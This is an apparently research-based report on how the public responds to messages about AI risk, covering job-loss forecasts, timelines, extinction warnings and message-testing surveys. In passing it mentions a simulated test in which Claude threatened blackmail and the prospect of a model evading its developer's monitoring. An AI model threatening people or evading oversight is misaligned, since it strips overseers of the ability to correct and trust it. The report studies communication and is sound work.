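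More of the Swedes (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job. Someone could expect the first without the second if they imagined a superintelligence that couldn't do manual work, but people more likely judged each scenario separately. Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. About 11% of the most optimistic group expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65% of a more ambivalent group. People with higher education had 1.69 times the odds of being in the optimistic group rather than the ambivalent one, so campaigners can't assume that educated audiences already share the worry.

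So the idea that people already expected AI soon explains less than the AIMS medians suggest. It also fits badly with the 2060 result, because a person who truly expected AI to take over most work by 2026 should have found a date of 2060 reassuring.

### Dates and personal stakes

People can expect dramatic AI progress soon without expecting it to affect them much. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey report from Anthropic, found that 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and over half.

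That 5% doesn't mean workers feel safe. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. An employer can cut a job long before AI can do 80% of it, so the two findings are compatible. Together they suggest that a forecast of AI's abilities is an indirect way to appeal to someone's fears about their own job.

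Information about a person's own occupation seems to have more effect on their politics. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh gave American workers estimates of the probability of job loss in their occupation, and this changed how much taxation and government support they wanted. Menon and Zhang varied the year and left readers to work out what it meant for them. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that personal relevance explains the contrast, but it has the most direct experimental support of the three explanations. Disbelief could also be part of the explanation, since a reader may both doubt the date and feel that it concerns somebody else.

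Menon and Zhang connect their result to a wider literature in which making risks feel closer does not necessarily raise support for policies against them. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested this for climate change by having participants read a message from either a person or a child living in the future. Compared with a control group, they felt worse about a future without climate action and better about one with it. But they also thought the future with action was less likely, by 0.42 points after the person's message and 0.30 after the child's. An exploratory analysis that accounted for these reactions found no further gain in policy support from either message, and a small loss (−0.18) from the child's.

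Politics may also be an obstacle. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in three countries and concluded that politicising AI reduces the issue's potential to mobilise people.

Outside the laboratory, forecasts of job loss don't seem to move voters much. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, point to Andrew Yang's campaign for the 2020 US presidential election, which centred on technological unemployment and failed to catch on. They also caution that experiments in which people imagine losing their jobs to AI may not predict real behaviour. Free Systems expects a backlash to come from actual job losses, and guesses that it will take a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment and a clear public story that AI is to blame. If so, a forecast would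 not cause a backlash by itself, whatever date it gave.

### *AI 2027* and dates that move

*AI 2027* is probably the best-known attempt to make a near date vivid to outsiders. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published it in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. This shows that the scenario got attention, which is useful to a campaign, but not that it changed his mind about the date or about policy. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that many ordinary readers dismissed the scenario, but only a survey or an experiment could confirm that.

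Activists disagree about how much the dates matter. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite halt to developing the most advanced models, accepts that a scenario like *AI 2027* can be useful for outreach. But she argues that most forecast updates are irrelevant to anyone with a robust plan, and that a plan that depends on every small update is probably too fragile to pursue.

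The authors' dates have moved more than once. Kokotajlo's median estimate was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The dates changed again the next spring, when Kokotajlo reminded readers in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but the scenario's title is fixed, and someone who knows only the title will call it wrong if nothing dramatic has happened by the end of 2027.

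AI forecasts have also erred by predicting dates that were too late. In 2021, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first "truly general AI" would arrive in 2049. Its estimate moved to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this history to argue that not knowing the date is no reason to think it distant. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* similarly argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. Tech Policy Press's *Artificial intelligence and the ever receding horizon of the future* takes a more sceptical view of this uncertainty, arguing that AI's proponents find a speculative future easier to confront than regulation of present harms.

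### What happens after a false alarm

The best evidence on whether false alarms make people trust later warnings less comes from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different shares of false tornado warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher, other things being equal. The natural interpretation is that residents had learned to ignore the warnings, though Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, not residents' beliefs.

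*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) suggests that the damage from false alarms depends on how a warning is worded. Participants decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing temperatures did, and it also led to better decisions.

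A forecast about AI differs from a tornado warning in ways that could help or hurt the forecaster. A tornado either arrives within the hour or doesn't, and the same residents hear warnings year after year. A date for AI may be years away, the forecaster often revises it before then, and people can argue afterward about whether the forecast came true. They could argue about the 2026 date in Menon and Zhang's experiment, for example. Antoniades and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was still no systematic evidence of widespread job loss, but the wording in the experiment was that AI *could* replace workers, and someone determined to defend the forecast could say that AI now can.

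LeClerc and Joslyn's result favours giving the public a range or a probability, such as a 50% chance by 2032, over a single year. That makes a weaker headline, but Menon and Zhang's experiment gives little reason to think it would make people much less concerned. Researchers could also use Menon and Zhang's participants to test more directly whether a forecast that seems to have failed reduces trust in later forecasts. In 2024, some participants read that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, and others read that it would arrive in 2060. Researchers could ask both groups in 2027 how much they trust experts' forecasts about AI and compare their answers.

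## Experiments that warned people about extinction or loss of control

In September 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and other technology executives called for AI development to slow down, saying AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity. Critics soon replied that such warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called them "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She noted that they came just as opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The science writer Philip Ball made a similar complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) did too, and also treated the warnings as a bid for investment.

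Critics have objected to warnings about extinction since at least 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates extreme risks, quotes an editorial in *Nature* from that year that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Critics may mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms, or that companies and governments do less about those harms. Survey experiments can test the first claim fairly easily, but not the second.

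### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), ran the largest test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

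In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. To keep differences in style from affecting the answers, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the *New York Times*.

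In February they asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They later realised that this "capability" question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings were higher than the control group's by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, about 6% of the scale's range. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question on a ten-point scale in June, the difference was 0.31 points, a smaller share of the range, and it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 predictions in advance, so without a correction a few would probably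 have looked significant by chance.

If extinction talk distracts people, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of present harms. Six of the seven estimates went up instead.

| How people rated present harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines, first test | Effect in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.14 |
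| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the February rise of 0.18 was clearly significant after the correction. That rise suggests that alarming headlines can make AI look worse in general, which would be the opposite of distraction.

The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for the critics, and it only just missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may well find a biased hiring decision less important. But the June experiment was larger, and each participant rated every statement about present harms rather than one chosen at random. Its result for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two experiments is a fall of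 roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results justify. Hoes and Gilardi describe those results as showing no consistent evidence of distraction.

They also found that people rated present harms as considerably more likely than catastrophe, whatever headlines they had read. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, presents this as a finding about alarm. But participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. The ten-point scale of significance probably doesn't separate bad outcomes from catastrophic ones well, since the literal reading is that participants thought human extinction would be about as significant as biased algorithms or misinformation. If so, the scale is also a poor way to detect distraction from present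 harms.

### Attention that people have to ration

Talk of extinction could take news coverage, funding and legislative time away from present harms even if the public stays just as worried about those harms. A survey respondent can rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but editors, foundations and legislatures have limited space, money and time to divide between them. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this effect. Their participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from months of coverage.

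Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that warnings about extinction have already influenced governments in this way. Its main American example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. The order mentioned civil rights, competition and labour, but according to the essay it reserved its strongest obligations for the largest models. Britain went further, with a taskforce (now part of the AI Security Institute) whose mandate centred on extreme risks. The essay concedes that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms.

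These examples show what governments chose to emphasise, but not what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have adopted stronger rules against discrimination instead, or no rules at all. Researchers could learn more by briefing randomly chosen legislative staff on extinction, present harms or both, and then tracking which hearings and bills their offices pursued. Lennard's point that the warnings are convenient for the companies is even harder to test on the public, because it concerns what executives would otherwise have to answer for.

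### Fearful and hopeful versions of the same warning

For a master's dissertation, a student wrote three full articles about catastrophic risk from AI, which gave readers more of the message than a few headlines would. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of the articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused them or because they got out of control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

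The fearful article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the fearful article chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people out of 300 rather than 6. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. They found the article less credible than readers found the others, so it might have had a larger effect if they had believed it more.

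The results for policy were different. The student asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the control group. Support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance, so this isn't good evidence that hope works better than fear. The results do suggest that a campaign can be less frightening without losing support for regulation, probably because the hopeful article also persuaded readers that regulation would work, as the weak form of Witte's model would predict.

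The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Readers who felt afraid were more likely to support a pause, and those who felt hopeful were less likely to. That makes sense, because someone who has just read that researchers are making good progress on safety has less reason to want a pause. A group that wants an agency might therefore need a different message from a group that wants a pause, even if they agree about the danger.

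The fearful and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read about or discuss the risks in the next six months, but nobody checked whether they did.

The student acknowledged weaknesses in the study, including testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone could explain the differences between them. The explanations based on fear, credibility and belief in regulation are less certain than the comparisons between articles, because the student could control which article people read but not how they felt or what they believed.

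Still, support for regulation rose, whereas Menon and Zhang found that forecasts of job loss did not change people's views on policy. The kind of policy may explain the difference. An agency that approves AI systems is an obvious response to dangerous AI, and few voters have a settled opinion about one. Most already have views on taxes and welfare, so a forecast about AI has to be more persuasive to change their support for a universal basic income.

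### Which argument for extinction risk works best?

Both experiments used messages that combined several points. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from the research group AI Impacts, describes an informal attempt to test the arguments one at a time. Katja Grace and Nathan Young surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, with about 500 people in the main one.

Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause humans to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Each then read one of ten arguments or a placebo argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate. AI Impacts also published the ten real arguments on its wiki, with counterarguments to each.

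| Argument | Reasoning | A counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control through inferiority | AI will make better decisions than people, so people will hand over most decisions and with them the future | People already use software far better than themselves without losing power to it |
| Loss of control through speed | Events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices about them | AI may also speed up the ways in which people take part |
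| Second species | Humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities, and AI will be superior to humans | Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not come to dominate them |
| Human non-alignment | AI will give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic | This applies to anything that gives people power |
| Expert opinion | The median expert often puts the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at between 0.4% and 5% | Most of these experts have no record of forecasting skill |

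In the main round, where participants did not see the counterarguments, 20% of the 500 people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as this one (about 100 to 75) would occur by chance about one time in 14.

Many of the changes probably had nothing to do with the argument. Some participants gave their estimates with a slider, while others typed a number or clicked a button for a range. Estimates given with a slider moved more in both directions, no doubt because it is hard to land on the same number twice. The format also affected the starting estimates, which were substantially lower among people who used buttons. Young suggested that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer look more acceptable. Overall,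 the starting estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, but they are hard to take at face value because they depended so much on the answer format.

Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of control (human non-alignment, dangerous tools and speed) raised estimates the most, followed by arguments about AI as a new kind of agent or species. The survey is far too small to show that campaigners should talk about the pace of change instead of AI takeover.

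If 500 people are divided evenly among eleven arguments, about 45 people read each one. If all eleven were equally persuasive, each with a 20% chance of raising a reader's estimate, an average of 9 of the 45 readers would raise their estimates. That number would vary by chance from one argument to the next, with a standard deviation of √(45 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.7 people. The highest of the eleven counts would typically be about 13 and the lowest about 5. The "best" argument would appear to work on 29% of readers and the "worst" on 11%, even though they were equally persuasive.

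The ratings of how compelling the arguments were have the same problem. The averages all lay between 2 and 3. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about a point, the averages of two groups of 45 must be about 0.4 apart for the difference to be statistically significant, and most pairs of arguments were probably closer than that. Grace called the survey "small and scrappy" and did not present the order as firm.

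#### The music argument

The placebo was introduced to participants as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates.

With 45 people per argument, the placebo's exact position in either list means little, but it should have ranked well below the other arguments in both, and it didn't in either. Perhaps people were rating how reasonable the text sounded, and the placebo's claim about AI and music is reasonable. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. This should worry anyone who chooses campaign messages by asking people which they find most convincing, because a message can be convincing without being about the danger.

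#### Why expert opinion did worst

The argument from expert opinion was the least successful at raising estimates, although campaigners often rely on it. The Center for AI Safety's statement, for example, is little more than a list of distinguished signatories.

A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested a simple explanation. The argument told people that experts put the chance of disaster at up to about 5%, but the average participant had already said 24%. Someone who trusted the experts should therefore have lowered their estimate, which would have counted as a failure to persuade them. If this is right, the low number was the problem, and the result is little evidence about whether experts are persuasive. A warning that mentions the experts without giving their number might be more persuasive, although it would also tell people less.

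### When the other side gets a reply

The biggest change in the AI Impacts surveys came from counterarguments, which campaigners can't control. The first round listed them beneath the argument, and of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If people who moved were equally likely to go up or down, a split that lopsided would happen only about one time in 80. The fall confused Grace and Young at first, because many of the same people said they found the argument fairly compelling. When they removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates went up overall.

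This comparison is weaker evidence than a proper experiment, because the people who saw counterarguments and the people who didn't took part in different rounds. The layout also favoured the sceptics by giving them the last word. A commenter proposed adding a response to each counterargument, which might cancel the effect or reverse it again.

Even so, the result affects how to read every other experiment in this section. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and the student's articles came with no reply from a sceptic, but outside an experiment, someone who hears that AI could end humanity will usually also hear that this is science fiction or a sales pitch, often in the same news report. One-sided experiments probably overestimate how far a warning moves people who also hear the sceptics, and nobody has run a large experiment on extinction warnings that would show by how much.

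### News stories about risks and benefits

Researchers studied the effects of one-sided messages about AI in general before they studied extinction warnings. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an early experiment with a representative sample of Americans. Some participants read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it brings many dangers and could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read the grim one, and 58% among those who read neither. Adding pictures, including menacing film robots, made no difference.

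Mentioning the end of humanity lowered support for AI by about three percentage points, at a time when few people had used a chatbot. This suggests that merely raising the subject doesn't change many minds.

A longer message had more effect. In May 2024 another team surveyed 3,165 Americans and gave some of them a mock news article of just over 400 words. One article said AI would bring better health care, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other covered the same subjects but focused on errors, surveillance and children who never learn to write. The control group read only a short definition of AI.

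On a seven-point scale of how good or bad AI's effects would be, the favourable article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 0.80. The unfavourable article also raised support for federal regulation (by 0.21 points) and agreement that scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI (by 0.31). It lowered trust in science by 0.22 points, which could be a drawback for campaigners who rely on scientists as messengers. The favourable article did not reduce support for regulation, so people who expect AI to do a lot of good still want government oversight.

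This experiment is only indirect evidence about extinction warnings, because the unfavourable article was mostly about everyday harms. Its effects may also be slightly inflated. The team removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, but could not screen the control group in the same way because it had no article to read. The groups that read an article therefore contained fewer careless participants than the control group. Removing inattentive people is reasonable when estimating how a warning affects those who read it, but an estimate of an advertising campaign's effect has to include people who scroll past.

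*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about AI risk. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more after stories with identifiable individual victims than after stories that gave statistics. The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, since people rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. This approach is awkward to apply to extinction, because everyone is a victim, though a writer could still follow one family through it.

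### Does it help to describe AI as if it were human?

People who warn about loss of control often say that an AI system "wants" something or "decides" to deceive its developers. Critics think this language misleads the public. If they are right, it should make people more likely to believe that AI could turn against them. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested this on 815 Americans without a computing background between January and May 2026.

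The researchers took neutral articles about two kinds of AI, large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and the recommendation systems that suggest films or products, and edited each into a human-like version and a mechanical one. For example, a human-like version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while its mechanical counterpart said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read the "Doomsday" packet, which combined a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's account of a simulated test in which its model Claude threatened blackmail.

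Human-like wording made no detectable difference to people's views on loss of control. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the data were about seven times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had a meaningful one. For articles about language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive. Campaigners who say that a model "thinks" probably won't change readers' views on loss of control much, at least after one sitting.

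The results for the Doomsday packet are harder to interpret because the researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading. Beforehand, participants said whether they agreed that AI can influence opinions, that people may come to rely on it too much, and that more advanced systems may be harder to override. Afterwards, they said whether they agreed that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, that people may be unable to control the harm it does, and that people may no longer be able to turn it off. The later statements are more extreme, and average agreement fell in every group.

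| Packet | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, mechanical wording | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, mechanical wording | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| Doomsday | 3.21 | 3.07 |

The researchers assigned the packets at random and asked everyone the same questions after reading. People who read the Doomsday packet ended up about 0.6 points more worried about losing control than those who read about recommendation systems, which is far too much to be chance. They were only about 0.2 points above those who read about language models, and that gap is borderline. These comparisons between groups don't rely on the before-and-after change in the last row. That change suggests the Doomsday packet made people slightly less worried, but the researchers' own test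 of it was inconclusive.

The neutral articles on language models seem to have caused much of the change in readers' answers. One explained that even experts don't know why these models perform so well, which bears directly on the statement that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands. A plain account of how little developers understand may therefore move readers' answers most of the way toward the Doomsday group's without mentioning disaster.

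The Doomsday packet had clearer effects on other views. On a question asked the same way both times, readers' opinion of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, while opinion rose slightly in the other groups. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing. This could be a problem for groups that warn of catastrophe to win support for mandatory tests, because people may come away more frightened of AI but less convinced that testing would help.

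## Contests between messages about concrete harms and extinction

An advertisement rarely has room for more than one warning, so a campaign needs to compare warnings with each other as well as with no warning. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore tested messages against one another, looking for those that would make people more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels, then weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. The Seismic Foundation worked with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, on the study.

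The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Some stated a risk, while others appealed to consensus or told a one-sentence story. One message on mental health read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more inclined to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

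### From choices to scores

People tend to rate almost every message highly when they rate them one at a time. Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, avoids this by making them choose between messages. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages selected at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four.

Suppose one set contains messages about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and a respondent picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs. Jobs ranks above the other three, and children and inequality both rank above extinction. The order of children and inequality remains unknown.

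Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages, for 60 views in total, so each message came up about 3.3 times per person on average. Across 1,063 people, each message appeared about 3,543 times. The simplest score for a message is the difference between the number of times people chose it as best and the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. Here are four invented messages that each appeared 3,500 times.

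| Invented message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1,225 | 525 | +0.20 |
| Divisive | 1,050 | 1,050 | 0 |
| Dull | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| Unpopular | 560 | 1,295 | −0.21 |

A score of zero can therefore mean that people disagreed strongly about a message or that hardly anyone noticed it. In the real test, the line about the therapist lowered the average for mental health. The other two mental health messages averaged about zero.

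### Why one theme had to come last

In this test, people picked one "best" and one "worst" message from each set, making 15,945 choices of each kind. The scores therefore had to balance out around zero however good or bad the messages were, and one theme had to finish last unless they all tied.

Suppose that 10% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, and that people pick the messages that affect them most. A message about jobs raises the figure to 22%, one about children to 20% and one about extinction to 14%. MaxDiff would rank extinction last, probably with a negative score, even though that message persuaded four more people in every hundred to sign. If all three messages instead put people off, so that only 9%, 8% and 4% signed, MaxDiff would give the same order. A campaign therefore couldn't use the scores to find out whether its messages increased or reduced signatures.

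The method also doesn't capture how worried people are overall. Someone frightened by all 18 messages and someone bored by all 18 could make identical choices in a MaxDiff survey. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 AI concerns separately and found that one underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers, so someone who worries about job loss is likely to worry about many other effects of AI too. Market researchers sometimes give MaxDiff scores a fixed reference point by adding a question after each set, such as whether all, some or none of the four messages would make the respondent act.

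Even with a fixed point, respondents would only be predicting their own reactions. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after a message, or compare respondents with a control group. People sometimes misjudge what persuades them, as with the argument about music in the AI Impacts survey.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

Whether three messages can represent a theme is a bigger source of uncertainty than the number of respondents. With about 3,500 appearances per message, the standard error of a typical score is between 0.01 and 0.02, depending on how consistently each person chose. But if messages on the same subject typically differ by 0.1 because of their wording, the average of three is uncertain by about 0.06 as an estimate for the whole theme. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that theme matters more than style, but one sentence can shift a theme's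 average a lot, as the therapist line shows.

That line failed even though stories about individual victims did well in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*. This may be because participants in that study read a whole story, while a single first-person sentence beside three rival messages gives readers much less to respond to.

The order of the themes also does not fully fit the idea that concrete harms are more persuasive than abstract ones. Mental health and inequality are present-day concerns, yet they did worse than weapons of mass destruction, which few people have ever encountered. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about global security probably raised the scores for weapons. That is plausible, but it would mean that people can find a catastrophic danger compelling when it involves a kind of weapon they already fear. Existential risk may have scored poorly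 more because AI was the cause of the disaster than because of the disaster's scale.

Some groups differed from the overall pattern:

- **Age:** People aged 65 and over, especially those with adult children, responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. Inequality did best among those aged 25 to 34, and mental health did relatively well among those aged 35 to 44.
- **Vote:** Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to people who had voted for Donald Trump, and to the oldest respondents.
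- **Gender and parenthood:** Women responded more strongly than men to messages about children, which were also the second choice of people without children.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk ranked last or second to last of six themes in most demographic groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Their abstract describes the results as more uniform, calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The groups are much smaller than the full sample, so their rankings are less certain than the overall one. Still, a campaign aimed at students has less reason to avoid the subject than one aimed at older people.

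### A randomised trial in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements and advises campaigners, proposed a comparison of AI harms in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding appeal on Manifund. It planned to show different harms to different groups, then measure what people intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

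In a March 2026 randomised trial, 3,467 British participants read about AI harms before answering questions. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Extinction therefore came last in two countries under two different methods, so its low ranking in October 2025 is probably not due to three badly written American messages. But the top score of exactly 100 suggests that the British index also scores harms relative to one another. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that reading about it failed to make people more willing to act.

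The evidence about which message works best is much less consistent. Environmental harm, which did best in the British trial, wasn't among the six American themes. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries in June 2025, slightly more people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%), yet messages about relationships did worse than messages about jobs in the British trial. Neither result is much evidence about messages on children, because damage to relationships covers adults too.

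Focus groups give another reason for caution about messages on job loss. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about losing work but rarely saw it as a political matter. Many felt responsible for retraining or protecting their own position. If this view is common, a message about jobs could win a contest but mainly lead people to retrain.

### Which harm should a campaign mention first?

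Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigns start with concrete harms, even if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. They argue that when few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and political leaders largely decide the policy, which in the United States currently favours rapid AI development. Campaigns about jobs and children could make voters care. Their different worries might then combine into a general demand for regulation, much as air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single environmental agenda.

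An outcry over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers, and protection for whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that governments could build on the same rules to deal with catastrophic risks, though they accept that this "spillover" might not happen. A campaign could win only age limits or parental controls, which might calm the public without giving regulators wider powers. It could also provoke companies into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic.

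Whether rules made to protect children would help with loss of control depends on their details. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, for example, reveals little about whether a model would evade its developer's monitoring. But a regulator with the power to delay a release until an outside auditor has examined the model could also order tests for loss of control, if the law lets it choose the tests. Rules for products on sale would still miss dangers that arise inside a company, such as the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

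Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen material about self-harm and suicide on social media, helped build support for it. The law went well beyond such material, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. However, expanding a law from one online harm to others is a much smaller step than moving from child safety to control over how companies develop AI.

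California's experience suggests that the two kinds of law can also advance separately. In 2025 its legislature passed SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. SB 53 did not need a popular law about children to pass first. Those who favour concrete messages can reply that SB 53 is fairly mild, and that the governor vetoed a stronger bill the year before. Public pressure may matter most for rules that companies are determined to stop.

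People who prefer to warn about extinction directly can cite audiences that such warnings seem to have moved. At the Harvard book talk, Kestin and Soares found that the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI has won the public backing of more than a hundred British parliamentarians, partly through briefings. These cases are evidence that direct warnings can work, but none included a rival message about jobs or children, so they don't show that direct warnings work better than messages about concrete harms.

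The choice of opening message also affects who joins. Some people worry seriously about AI's present harms but think the arguments that AI could cause extinction are wrong, or serve as advertising for AI companies. A movement devoted to extinction risk would lose those people. But a campaigner who worries mainly about extinction and talks only about children may look manipulative when the public finds out.

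Campaigners sometimes compare turnout to judge which message works better, but these comparisons are hard to interpret. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes far less effort than joining a march, and people have an obvious reason to oppose a large building near their homes. The London march also wasn't purely about extinction, since the coalition's demands included binding citizens' assemblies on AI as well as a global pause in the most advanced research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

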